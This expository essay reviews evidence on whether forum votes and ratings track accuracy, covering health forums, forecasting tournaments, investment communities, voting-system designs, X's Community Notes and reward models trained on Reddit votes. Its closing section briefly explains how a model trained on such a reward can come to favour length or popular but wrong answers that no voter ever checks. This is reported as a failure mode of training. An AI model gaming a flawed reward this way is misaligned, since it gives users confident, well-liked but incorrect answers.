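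Most of the ratings were favorable. In 79 assessments, raters described the information as somewhat or very inaccurate 11 times, and three times they said the poster might act in a way that endangered someone's health. But each rater judged a whole discussion, including any corrections to bad advice. In one Mumsnet discussion, a parent asked whether to expose a five-month-old baby to chickenpox on purpose. Some people replied that it would do little harm, others called it dangerous, and the parent decided that a child should be at least two. The discussion led to a sensible decision, but rating it as a whole doesn't show whether the best reply was at the top.

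The study didn't compare ratings with votes, so, like the Polish study, it gives neither measure of accuracy. Reddit had the largest share of ratings at the best end of the scale (22%, against 12% for Patient and 6% for Mumsnet) but also at the worst end (5%, against 1% and 2%). The study covered eight or nine discussions per site, so these differences could easily reflect the choice of questions.

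The published ratings allow a rough test of lay judgment, because doctors and lay raters both assessed 12 of the discussions. The two groups' average accuracy ratings for each discussion correlate at about 0.64. Parents ranked the five chickenpox discussions in almost the same order of accuracy as the doctors did, and the two groups differed mainly in how far apart they rated them. The doctors rated one discussion, about a photo of a child's spots, much lower than the others, while the parents rated it no worse than the next lowest.

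This suggests that people with some experience of a condition can recognize better information about it, though they may not recognize how bad the worst information is. The evidence is limited. Often only one or two people from each group rated a discussion, and with 12 discussions the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. The raters also read the discussions on the original sites, so those who read Reddit discussions could see which comments other people had upvoted. They had also agreed to assess accuracy, unlike most people who upvote comments.

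## Forecasting and investment communities, where outcomes settle the question

Forecasting and investment communities offer the cleanest test of whether readers can recognize a good judgment, because later events show who was right. If a forecasting site asks in March whether a government will fall by December, anyone can check the answer in December. Investment tips can be checked in a similar way against later stock prices. By contrast, doctors disagree about a photo of a rash, and trained reviewers disagree about whether code is safe.

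A single outcome is still a noisy standard. If an event has a true chance of 60%, a forecaster who says 70% is closer to the truth than one who says 40%, but the second will look better the 40% of the time that the event doesn't happen. A reader who always recognized the better forecast would seem right only 60% of the time. Averaging over many questions removes most of this noise, so it is easier to identify accurate forecasters than accurate single forecasts.

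### The Brier score

Researchers usually measure a forecast's accuracy with the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is

(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the event doesn't happen, the same forecast scores 0.49. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Some researchers add the squared errors for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every figure, so the 70% forecast scores 0.18.

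The score rewards honesty. Someone who believes that an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 by saying so, and a worse score of 0.30 by claiming to be certain. Upvotes don't penalize exaggeration, and a comment that sounds certain may well attract more of them.

### Pooled forecasts and upvoted comments

Forecasting sites collect both probability estimates and votes on comments, and the two are easy to confuse. On Good Judgment Open, a public site for forecasts about politics and economics, users enter a probability and can explain their reasons in a comment. Combining the probabilities gives a pooled forecast. Other users can upvote the comments, but those votes rate the arguments, not the probabilities.

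Like the doctors' pooled diagnoses, pooled forecasts come closer than upvotes to the situation in Condorcet's jury theorem, so their success is not evidence that upvotes work. Suppose five people put the chance of a coup at 10%, 20%, 20%, 30% and 90%, and the person who said 90% writes the most vivid comment and gets the most upvotes. If there is no coup, the median forecast of 20% has a squared error of 0.04, compared with 0.81 for the forecast in the top comment.

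The comments do contain useful information. *Written Justifications are Key to Aggregate Crowdsourced Forecasts* (2021) found that, on Good Judgment Open data, models using the question and the written reasons predicted outcomes significantly better than weighted pooling of the probabilities during the first three quarters of the time a question was open. The models did not use the forecasters' identities. This does not establish whether readers upvote the comments that contain the information.

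No published study appears to have compared upvotes on the forecasting sites Good Judgment Open or Metaculus with the accuracy of the commenters' forecasts. The nearest evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. In the winning team's system, people explained their forecasts on one platform, and forecasters on another saw some of the explanations as anonymous tips, rated each tip's usefulness from 1 to 5, and could then revise their own forecasts.

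### Tips that readers liked and tips that helped

Schwartz, Rouhizadeh and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting*, analyzed 8,498 tips that had at least ten words and three ratings. They compared three measures:

- **Rating:** the average usefulness score readers gave the tip.
- **Influence:** how often readers changed their forecasts after seeing it.
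- **Benefit:** how often those changes made the forecasts more accurate, counting each change simply as better or worse.

Data on benefit were available for the 4,317 tips that had led to at least one change. Ratings correlated at 0.45 with influence but only 0.01 with benefit, and influence correlated at 0.06 with benefit. Readers tended to act on the tips they rated highly, but acting on them helped no more than acting on tips they rated poorly.

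The benefit scores were considerably noisy, since many rested on a single reader's change, but noise can't fully explain this result. Even if only a tenth of the variation in benefit was real, correcting for that would raise the correlation only from 0.01 to 0.03, and the top of the margin of error would be about 0.13.

A more serious limit is that the benefit measure can't score a tip that correctly confirms what readers already think, because such a tip changes no forecasts. The study therefore tested whether ratings identify tips that improve other people's forecasts, which isn't quite the same as identifying correct tips.

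A tip's length predicted its rating well (0.59), its influence less well (0.24) and its benefit hardly at all (0.02). The researchers then compared tips of similar length to look for features associated with each measure.

| Measure | Features of tips that did well |
|---|---|
| Rating | Parentheses, numbers, line breaks, quotations, past-tense verbs, references to news articles |
| Influence | Mostly the same, plus percentages and numbered lists |
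| Benefit | Adverbs, conjunctions such as "though", "since" and "whereas", and words such as "no" and "unlikely" |

Readers rewarded tips that looked well researched, but the helpful tips were more often those that qualified a claim or argued that something wouldn't happen. One possible reason is that tournament questions often ask about dramatic events, most of which don't occur, so a tip arguing for "no" tends to move readers toward the correct answer.

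Schwartz and colleagues also report that readers were biased toward tips about oil and business deals. The evidence for this bias is weaker, because those tips were rated highly relative to their influence, and influence was a poor guide to benefit. News articles are a better example, since references to them distinguished highly rated tips from tips that improved forecasts.

The wording of the tips contained information that the readers missed. A statistical model trained on the text predicted benefit with a correlation of 0.21. The researchers tested it on 500 tips that had each led to more than three changes, so this test was less noisy than the comparison with ratings.

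### Ratings and the writer's own accuracy

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, used ratings from the same tournament to test whether well-rated explanations came with accurate forecasts. To account for differences in question difficulty, they compared each forecast's Brier score with that of the median of the previous 11 forecasts on the same question. Their sample had 5,190 explanations with 58,104 ratings from people who had not seen the writers' probabilities.

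They also analyzed a newer experiment on 24 questions whose outcomes became known in summer 2025. Participants rated how much an explanation helped them update their own forecasts. In both datasets, the researchers also compared the average rating of each person's explanations with that person's accuracy, including only people with at least ten rated explanations.

A correlation r can be turned into the chance that the higher-rated of two explanations came with the more accurate forecast. If ratings and accuracy both follow bell curves, the chance is

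1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Forecast accuracy doesn't follow a bell curve exactly, so the last column is approximate.

| What the ratings predicted | Sample | Correlation with accuracy | Chance that the higher-rated was more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecasts, tournament | 5,190 explanations | 0.07 | 52% |
| Single forecasts, newer experiment | 42,809 explanations | 0.19 | 56% |
| Forecasters, tournament | 141 people | 0.40 | 63% |
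| Forecasters, newer experiment | 2,221 people | 0.33 | 61% |

For single forecasts in the tournament, the ratings were barely better than chance. Noise in the outcomes is only part of the reason. The researchers also had GPT-4o score the same explanations for 60 patterns of reasoning, such as the use of past statistics or signs of overconfidence, and the combined score correlated with accuracy at 0.23. GPT-4o may have learned some of the outcomes in training, which would inflate that correlation. In the newer experiment, where the outcomes came after GPT-4o's training data ended, the correlation was 0.16, slightly below that of the human ratings.

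Tournament readers recognized many signs of an accurate forecast, giving higher ratings to factual, specific explanations and lower ones to those based on gut feeling. But they gave far too much weight to length. The square root of an explanation's word count correlated with its rating at 0.62 and with the accuracy of the forecast at −0.03. They also hardly marked down writers who expressed near-certainty, although this was the strongest sign of an inaccurate forecast in a regression on all the patterns. Raters often disagreed with each other (average kappa of 0.24).

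Low ratings were a better guide to forecast accuracy than high ones. Among the lowest-rated third of tournament explanations, the worst-rated came with clearly less accurate forecasts than the rest. Within the middle and top thirds, ratings had no detectable relationship with accuracy. The newer ratings distinguished better from worse forecasts across the whole range, but they still correlated most strongly with explanation length (0.53). The two datasets differed in their questions, participants and rating instructions, so it is hard to say why the newer ratings did better.

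Averages over many explanations were considerably more informative about the writer. This suggests that an author's average score over dozens of comments might be a fair guide to skill, even where the score on one comment is nearly useless. However, site reputation is usually a total, which also rises with the number of posts.

### How to find accurate forecasters

Forecasting researchers can test track records directly because they can compare forecasts with outcomes. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied 326 volunteers who each made at least five forecasts in a 2018 tournament with 188 questions. Before the tournament, they spent about 50 minutes on tests of reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge.

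Reasoning scores correlated with accuracy at only about 0.2. Past performance predicted accuracy better than reasoning scores did once as few as 20 questions had been resolved. Until about 40 questions had been resolved, the most useful part of a person's record was the number of forecasts they had made, probably because active people revised their forecasts when news arrived. After that, past accuracy was the best predictor.

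The researchers then gave more weight to people with higher predicted skill when pooling forecasts on 64 later questions. On the doubled version of the Brier score, the pooled forecast improved from 0.271 to between 0.236 and 0.251, depending on how they estimated skill. Even weights based only on the initial tests, age, gender and education gave 0.239, so the exact method mattered less than having some way to tell skilled from unskilled forecasters. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) similarly cite work suggesting that a crowd's skill may matter more than how its forecasts are combined.

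Forecasting sites reward participation as well as accuracy. In 2020, Good Judgment Open offered badges for explaining a forecast and let users upvote comments, while Metaculus ranked members by points that accumulated with activity. Some forecasters defend such rewards, arguing that if sites ranked people only by accuracy, people might avoid hard questions to protect their rank and weaker forecasters might leave. Strong forecasters might also keep useful evidence to themselves, since one person can rise only if another falls. Even a mediocre forecaster can improve everyone's forecasts by posting a good source.

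On this argument, people upvote to thank someone for helping the group, not to certify accuracy. The tournament data give the argument only limited support, because highly rated tips didn't improve readers' forecasts more than other tips did. Upvotes could still be worthwhile if they encourage people to explain their reasoning at all, which the tournament studies didn't test.

Other forecasters think respect from fellow forecasters is a better guide to skill than any available score, because leaderboards reward activity and lucky extreme bets. They concede that articulate people probably earn more respect than their accuracy deserves. The correlations of 0.33 and 0.40 for individual forecasters fit this view fairly well. Readers can learn something about who forecasts well from that respect, but they can learn more from a record of resolved questions.

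### Stock tips on WallStreetBets

Outcomes are harder to interpret on investment forums. A tip can be true and still earn nothing if the share price already reflects it. A tip may also succeed because it was popular, if upvotes spread it to people who then buy the stock. In January 2021, members of the subreddit WallStreetBets bought shares in the video game retailer GameStop. The rising price forced funds that had bet against the company to buy shares too, which pushed the price up further.

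Buz and de Melo (2021), in *Should You Take Investment Advice From WallStreetBets?*, collected 778,288 posts from January 2019 to April 2021, excluding those with a score below 1. On average, the forum's buy and sell signals were no more accurate than random ones in the short term. But the stocks that members discussed most gained about 480% in the last year and about 200% over three years, far more than the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

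The returns on the most-discussed stocks are weak evidence of good judgment. The three-year period begins before the first post in the data, so nobody could have earned the whole gain by following the forum. Members may also talk most about stocks that have already risen, and they can mention a stock often without approving of it.

The forum's upvotes mostly went to posts other than tips, so the top of the page is not a list of the community's best investment advice. Of the 100 posts with the highest scores, 32 were news, 32 were memes, and only one was "due diligence", the forum's term for a post that analyzes an investment. Among all tagged posts, 8.6% were news and 4.5% were due diligence.

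Researchers disagree about whether the due diligence posts give good investment advice. *Place Your Bets?* found that they predicted returns before the GameStop episode but not afterwards, when many more of them promoted attention-grabbing stocks. Money reported an earlier analysis of more than 2,000 posts from 2018 to 2020, in which stocks gained an average of 1.1% within two days of a buy recommendation. Wildi's *Is there good investment advice on r/wallstreetbets?* found little or no signal about future prices except for "meme" stocks like GameStop. *Democratization of Retail Trading* (2023) concluded that the forum may be a valuable source of advice.

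These results concern what the posts recommended and don't show whether posts with more upvotes did better. The decline after GameStop is still relevant to voting, because the quality of the advice fell even though the forum had grown from about 1.8 million subscribers at the start of 2021 to about 9.6 million by that spring.

### Rated ideas on Value Investors Club

A more direct test comes from Value Investors Club, a private website where professional investors, mostly hedge fund managers, post detailed investment ideas under pseudonyms. The club has at most 250 members and accepts about 6% of applicants. Members rate each other's ideas from 1 to 10 and must rate at least 20 a year. Ratings close two weeks after an idea appears, so members must rate it before they can see how it turns out.

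Gray and Kern, in *Do Fund Managers Identify and Share Profitable Ideas?*, examined all 3,273 ideas that members posted from 2000 to 2008. After excluding foreign shares and complex trades, they had 1,956 recommendations to buy US stocks and 242 to bet against them. In the year after a buy recommendation, the stock beat that of a company of similar size and valuation by about 7 percentage points on average. The results for bets against stocks were inconclusive.

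Gray and Kern then tested whether higher-rated ideas earned more, adjusting for company size, valuation, recent returns and trading volume. They left out the first month's return because early price movements could have affected the ratings. Higher-rated ideas did better from the second to the sixth month, and the difference was statistically significant when they compared each stock with a portfolio of similar ones. The link weakened over longer periods and when they compared each stock with a single matched company instead, and they call the evidence weak.

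The club's lowest-ever rating shows why the first month had to be excluded. On 14 September 2008 a member recommended buying shares in the investment bank Lehman Brothers, and the idea ended with a rating of 1.3. The next day another member pointed out that Lehman had already filed for bankruptcy, so some of the low ratings probably came from people who knew about the filing.

Conditions at the club favored accurate ratings. The raters were professionals who judged written analyses of several hundred to a few thousand words and knew the authors only by pseudonym. However, the club had already screened out most poor investors, which left smaller differences in quality to detect, and stock returns are so noisy that a test on a few thousand ideas could miss a moderate effect. Members' own purchases may also have raised the prices of ideas they liked, which would make the ratings look more accurate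 than they were. This is more plausible because the club's gains were largest in small, thinly traded companies.

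## Whether a different voting system makes votes more accurate

A wrong answer can reach the top of a page because most voters believed it, or because the site collected and combined their votes badly. Hiding scores or shuffling answers can fix only the second problem. Some newer systems are designed to find the right answer even when most voters are wrong.

### Hidden scores and random order

Sites hide scores to reduce herding and shuffle answers to reduce position bias. In the earlier example, two equally good answers got 50 and 20 votes from 1,000 visitors because 60% of them read only the top one. If the site had ordered the answers randomly for each visitor, each answer would have had about 700 readers and 35 votes.

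If one of the answers is wrong, shuffling puts it first for 500 of the 1,000 visitors, and 300 of those 500 read nothing else. The site could shuffle for only the first 100 visitors and then sort by score, which would cut the 300 to 30. But after 100 visitors each answer would have only three or four votes, too few to tell a good answer from a bad one.

*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) describes an experiment by Lerman and Hogg that found a similar trade-off when people rated posts shown in different orders. Random order gave the least biased ratings but risked showing people many dull posts. Sorting by earlier upvotes gave inconsistent results because small early differences grew.

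Reddit offers moderators a "contest mode" that shuffles comments, hides scores and collapses replies. According to the blog post *A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job* (2019), the subreddit AmItheAsshole, where people ask who was at fault in a dispute, tried the mode on all new posts and found that discussion improved. The post's account is second-hand, and the subreddit's questions have no correct answers.

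Moderators can also hide only the scores, for up to a day after someone posts a comment. *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit* (Tausczik and Cupani, 2020) compared 34 programming and data science subreddits that did this with 34 similar ones that didn't.

| Measure | Scores visible | Scores hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with at least one reply | 71% | 80% |
| Replies with links, per post | 0.92 | 1.07 |
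| Blocks of code, per post | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Poor replies, per post | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Hiding scores was associated with more replies, both good and poor, but less code, which takes more effort to write. Tausczik and Cupani think that visible scores discourage newcomers but reward hard work. The study didn't measure whether the replies were correct. It counted a reply as poor if moderators deleted it or its score was zero or less, so its measure of quality depends partly on votes. The change was also mild, because half of the subreddits that hid scores did so for an hour or less, and readers could still see which comments were ahead by sorting them by score.

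Eliminating herding would not always make votes more accurate. In the earlier urn model, the less convincing of two answers was ahead after 97 votes 14% of the time when voters followed the score and 2% of the time when they judged independently. Hiding the score therefore makes the correct answer more likely to lead if it is the more convincing one, and less likely by the same amount if it is not.

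Shuffling doesn't remove the effect of style either. When Burghardt and colleagues tried to separate quality from position, they counted good writing as part of an answer's quality. A ranking free of position bias would still place the better-written answer higher.

A site can also leave the page unchanged and correct the scores afterwards. *Beyond Exchangeability* (2016) did this with Stack Exchange votes before Liu and colleagues did, using a model that tries to separate an answer's quality from the influence of earlier votes. Its advantage over simpler methods shrank as votes accumulated. The evidence that its estimates reflected quality was a better fit with the tone of readers' comments, but readers may be pleased with an incorrect answer.

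Some users would rather keep scores visible. When Tildes, a small discussion site, brought back comment vote counts, a user argued in *comment vote counts are now visible again* that without them, the views of the most talkative members look like those of the whole community. As a compromise, a contributor to LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, proposed hiding scores for a comment's first hour in *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment*.

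### Separate votes for quality and agreement

In June 2022 LessWrong began asking for two votes on each new comment. Readers use one, called karma, to show whether they value the comment, and the other to show whether they agree with it. Only karma affects the order of comments and the author's reputation. The Effective Altruism Forum adopted the system soon afterwards.

With two votes, a reader can reward a careful argument and still reject its conclusion. This helps only if readers keep the two judgments apart, and the evidence on that is thin. *overall karma vs agreement karma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found a strong relationship between the two scores and only a few kinds of exception. Readers suggested three reasons:

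- People overrate comments they agree with.
- True comments tend to be useful as well.
- Widely read comments collect more votes of both kinds.

Readership could have a large effect on both scores, because they are totals. If 200 people vote on a comment and 60% agree, its agreement score is +40. If 20 people vote on another and 95% agree, its score is only +18. GreaterWrong, an alternative way to read LessWrong, avoids this problem by showing the ratio of agree to disagree votes instead.

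Members can also cast strong votes, which count for more the more karma the member has. If a strong vote is worth six points and an ordinary one two, five strong votes equal fifteen ordinary ones. A high agreement score may therefore come from a few established members. One reader noticed that the comments with the highest agreement on the Effective Altruism Forum all defended someone, usually one of the movement's leaders, against criticism. Those votes seem to reflect loyalty more than fact-checking.

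Some LessWrong members had wanted the labels "true" and "false" for this reason. In an earlier trial, members voted on aim, clarity and seeking as well as truth, but one complained in *open thread jan 2022 vote experiment* (2022) that this made both voting and reading slower for little benefit.

No published study appears to have compared agreement scores with expert-judged accuracy, either on these forums or on a question-and-answer site. Copying LessWrong's rules exactly would do little for someone who reads only the first answer, because agreement votes don't affect the order. For the second vote to matter, a question-and-answer site would need to sort by agreement or at least show it prominently.

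### The surprisingly popular answer

Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a rule in 2017 that can pick the right answer when most people are wrong. Each person gives their own answer and predicts what share of people will give each answer. The rule then picks the answer that is more common than people predicted.

Their best-known example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is much better known, and according to *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021), the majority in real crowds often says yes. Suppose 60% say yes and 40% say no. Those who say yes expect 78% of people to agree with them. Those who say no know that the mistake is common, and they expect 66% to say yes. The average prediction is

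0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 66% = 73.2%

Only 60% actually said yes, so "yes" did worse than predicted. "No" got 40% when people expected 26.8%, so the rule picks "no".

Suppose people know how a crowd would answer in each of two possible worlds. If Philadelphia were the capital, 90% would say yes. If it weren't, 60% still would, because the city is famous. Nobody is certain which world is real, so everyone predicts a share between 60% and 90%. Someone who puts a 60% chance on Philadelphia being the capital predicts 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%, and someone who puts the chance at 20% predicts 66%. Philadelphia isn't the capital, so the actual share is 60%, which is lower than every prediction, and "yes" loses. If it were the capital, the actual share would be 90%, which is higher than every prediction, and "yes" would win.

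Under these assumptions, the rule almost certainly finds the correct answer if the crowd is large enough, even if the crowd does worse than guessing. But the people who are right must realize that others are wrong. Suppose the correct answer is "no", but 60% of people say yes. Those who say yes predict that 70% will say yes, while those who say no think the answer is obvious and predict only 40%. The average prediction is then 58%, below the actual 60%, so the rule picks "yes". Security experts who assume that everyone can see the hole in a piece of code would cause the same failure.

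The rule also assumes honest answers. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) points out that the original method was designed for people who don't act strategically. A company promoting its own answer could predict that almost nobody would choose it, which would make the answer's vote count look surprisingly high.

There appears to be no published test of surprisingly popular voting on a question-and-answer site, and it would be awkward to add to one. The site would have to hide scores, because people could otherwise copy their predictions of how others voted from the page. Predicting also gets harder quickly as the number of answers grows, since five answers have 120 possible rankings, too many for anyone to give a probability for each. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* therefore considers asking people to predict only the top answer or a single ranking.

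### Support from people who usually disagree

Community Notes, X's system of user-written corrections, discounts approval that comes from one side. Its main formula predicts each rating, with 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful:

predicted rating = μ + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful. The software estimates all the terms from the ratings, without information about anyone's politics. It assigns similar viewpoints to people who have rated the same notes in the same way. As Laprevotte explains in *Needs More Ratings* (2026), X publishes a note if its helpfulness is at least 0.40, its slant is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks.

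Suppose 100 people rate a note. Ninety have a viewpoint of +1 and find it helpful, while ten have a viewpoint of −1 and find it unhelpful. If μ and generosity add up to 0.2 for everyone, the note's fitted helpfulness is 0.3 and its slant is 0.5, since 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. X wouldn't publish the note, despite its 90% approval. If 70% of each side finds another note helpful, its slant is 0 and its helpfulness is 0.5, and X would publish it once it had enough ratings.

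### How accurate published notes are

Medical professionals judged 97% of the notes they examined about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). Laprevotte gives the share as 98%. The finding that a quarter of helpful health notes failed a check of their sources doesn't necessarily contradict this, because a note can be true and still cite the wrong page.

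In *COMMUNITYFACT*, Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) tested notes on politics and finance. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to turn helpful notes from 2025 into short claims, each labelled true or false according to the note. Team members who independently judged a sample of the claims agreed with 90.3% of the labels.

Not all of the other 9.7% were errors in the notes. Sometimes the software had changed a claim's meaning, for example by turning "the highest" into "among the highest". Some claims depended on disputed questions, such as the status of Kashmir, on which the note's writer and the checker could reasonably disagree. In other cases the note covered the background to a claim rather than the claim itself. The sample also left out notes that had lost their helpful status by March 2026, which probably raised the agreement rate.

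Accuracy also depends on whether notes appear on the right posts. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 19,042 posts that users had asked Grok, X's AI chatbot, to check. X displayed a note on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged inaccurate and 1.6% of those it judged accurate. Most of this difference came from the note writers, who had written critical notes on 25.4% of the inaccurate posts and 10.0% of the accurate ones. Among posts with a critical note, raters approved one on 27.5% of the inaccurate posts and 15.5% of the accurate ones. Grok's verdicts are not an expert standard, and more than a third of the notes displayed on "accurate" posts added context without disputing the main claim, so these figures probably understate how well the system works.

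Raters favor notes that cite sources. Solovev and Pröllochs (2025), in *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks*, found that the odds of a helpful rating were 2.7 times higher for notes with a link to an outside source. Notes that linked to highly partisan sites were rated less helpful, whichever side the sites favored. A link is a better sign of accuracy than good prose because readers can check the source, but a rater who sees a respectable address and doesn't open the page will miss a misquotation.

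Community Notes contributors often rely on professional fact-checkers, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025). Only 3.3% of the links that Solovev and Pröllochs counted went to fact-checking organizations, but half went to news outlets, several of which check facts themselves.

### Notes that vanish and notes that never appear

X updates a Community Note's status as ratings arrive, and locks the status two weeks after the note is written. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) covers 437,396 notes from November 2022 to July 2024. X displayed 10.0% of them at some point, but 30.2% of those later lost their helpful status and X stopped displaying them. This happened more often to notes on health and politics than to notes on other subjects.

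Displaying a note immediately increased the number of ratings by 39%. People who usually agreed with the author rated the note more favorably, while people who usually disagreed rated it less favorably, especially if the note later disappeared. When the researchers reran the algorithm without ratings from people who usually disagreed, helpfulness scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared.

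The researchers conclude that notes disappear mainly because of partisan voting, not poor quality. The rerun is weak evidence for this, because leaving out a note's critics would raise its score even if the critics were right. Critics also turned against notes citing high-quality sites, which is stronger evidence because it means bad sourcing was probably not their main reason. But the researchers didn't check whether the notes that disappeared were accurate.

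Many notes never collect enough ratings to be displayed. The formula pulls the helpfulness of every note toward zero, and the pull is strongest when ratings are few. By Laprevotte's calculation, a note with k ratings passes only if, on average, they exceed what the raters' habits and viewpoints predict by at least

0.40 × (1 + 8.97/k)

A note rated 0.6 above the prediction needs 18 ratings to pass, and one rated 0.5 above it needs 36. Laprevotte found 529,847 notes that met every condition of the main formula except helpfulness. About a third of them would pass if they got more ratings like the ones they already had. Among the older notes in that third, 44% received no more ratings from established raters after their first day.

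X publishes about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post, when most of the post's eventual viewers have already seen it. Meta, which uses a similar system, publishes 6%. Since July 2025, X has also let AI systems write notes, which increases the number of notes but not the number of people rating them.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when the evidence for it is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence for five notes that X published in the past. In a test on 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, the rule added 35,945 that X hadn't published. Randomly chosen raters found them helpful 85.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for the notes X chose, but these ratings don't measure accuracy. The rule would also be easier to abuse, since five established accounts working together could get 17.7% of the notes they targeted published, up from 4.0%.

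### Paid crowds and professional fact-checkers

Experiments with paid crowds avoid many of these problems because the researchers choose what people rate and how many people rate it. Chuai and colleagues cite experiments in which fairly small crowds, balanced between left and right, came close to the accuracy of professional fact-checkers. For *In Crowd Veritas*, Soprano (2023) collected thousands of judgments from workers on small-task websites and found that the judgments often matched the experts' verdicts. Their quality depended on timing and on the workers' experience, and improved over repeated rounds.

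Volunteers on a live site don't always do as well. *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025) cites research suggesting that community fact-checking still lags behind experts in many cases, and warns that a community can favor popularity over truth. Volunteers choose which notes to rate, and they tend to rate notes by political opponents as unhelpful. Paid workers who judge random statements have less reason to take sides, though their politics can still affect their judgments.

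This supports the idea that part of the error comes from how sites collect votes. Laypeople can often tell a true claim from a false one when someone asks them directly and pools their answers. However, the experiments mostly concern news and political statements, which laypeople can check with a search. They provide little evidence about how well laypeople can judge what is causing a rash or whether a piece of encryption code is secure.

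### The Community Notes rule on question-and-answer sites

No published study appears to have tried the Community Notes formula on a question-and-answer site. Low vote counts would be an obstacle. The 250 Stack Exchange communities in the study of page order averaged fewer than five votes per post (about 23 million votes on five million posts), while a note often needs dozens of ratings. A site could require fewer votes, but its verdicts would then rest on very little evidence.

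The formula would also miss mistakes that everyone shares. If programmers of every kind upvote a fix that accepts all security certificates, the formula would give the answer a high helpfulness score and no slant, so it would pass. The formula should help more where voters belong to camps, such as supporters of rival diets or programming languages.

This system might also help if experts and beginners vote differently. The software looks for whatever best explains who agrees with whom, whether or not that is politics. On a security site it could be expertise, and an answer would then need support from both specialists and beginners, so a small group of specialists would almost have a veto. But this requires enough specialists to vote, and the studies of insecure code suggest that they are scarce.

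## Training AI models on votes

AI developers can pay people to compare answers, but forum users have compared millions of them for free. A model trained on their votes learns to favor whatever voters rewarded, which may include length as well as whether an answer works. With enough data, training can average out random mistakes in the votes, but not mistakes that most voters share.

### From votes to a reward model

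Developers start by turning votes into preference pairs. A question whose three answers score 30, 12 and 5 gives three pairs, and in each pair the answer with the higher score counts as the preferred one. The developers then train a reward model, which reads a question and an answer and outputs a number r, the answer's reward. Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which links the rewards of two answers to the chance that people prefer one of them:

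P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If answer A's reward is 2 and answer B's is 1, the model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. Each time people preferred A, training raises A's reward and lowers B's. The change is large if the predicted chance of A winning was low, and small if it was high.

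In the basic version, a win by 55 votes to 40 counts as much as a win by 300 to 2. Only the difference between two rewards matters, so a reward doesn't measure how likely an answer is to be correct. The best of three wrong answers gets the highest reward of the three. Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic acknowledged in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) that where answers are simply right or wrong, it would be better to train a model to predict whether an answer is right.

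Developers then use the reward model to train the model that people will talk to, a process known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model being trained writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. Voters never see these answers, so nobody downvotes a bad one that the reward model scores highly.

### The Stanford Human Preferences data

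In 2023, Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues at Stanford released Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a public collection of about 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. The two comments in each pair reply directly to the same post.

Earlier comments have more time to collect votes, so the researchers kept a pair of comments only if the later one had the higher score. For example, if a 9:00 comment scored 40 and a 12:00 comment scored 55, they would keep the pair and treat the 12:00 comment as preferred. If the scores were reversed, they would drop the pair, because the 9:00 comment might owe its lead to its three extra hours.

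One rule in the dataset's README reverses the time order, with the preferred comment written "no later than" the other. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the README's introduction gives the order described above, and the data include the number of seconds from the other comment to the preferred one, which is never negative.

The rule removes the advantage of posting first, but not the effect of luck. In the urn model, a comment with a two-vote head start over an equally good later comment finishes ahead seven times in eight. The rule would drop those pairs and keep the one in eight that the later comment won by chance.

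The training data include only comments with a score of at least 2. This leaves out comments that readers voted down, which may include many of the most obviously wrong answers. A model trained on the data therefore mostly learns to tell popular answers from somewhat less popular ones.

Counting pairs also overstates the amount of evidence, because the same comment can appear in many of them. A post with 50 comments could supply up to 1,225 pairs. About a fifth of all pairs come from ChangeMyView, where people try to change a poster's opinion, and AskScienceFiction, where they discuss fictional worlds. Less than 2% come from AskDocs, the medical subreddit.

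The Stanford researchers say the labels are meant to reflect which comment is more helpful, and that the preferred one isn't necessarily more factual. Most comments cite no sources, though AskHistorians expects them. The researchers also warn about herding, citing the experiment with randomly assigned early upvotes, and say that independent voters might have preferred different comments. Stanford NLP's larger successor, *SHP-2*, adds data from Stack Exchange.

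### Predicting votes and predicting the truth

The Stanford team trained a language model on the pairs and tested it on posts it had not seen. The model picked the higher-scored comment 72% to 73% of the time overall, and 65% to 80% in individual subreddits. These figures measure how well the model predicts votes, not how often it picks the more correct comment.

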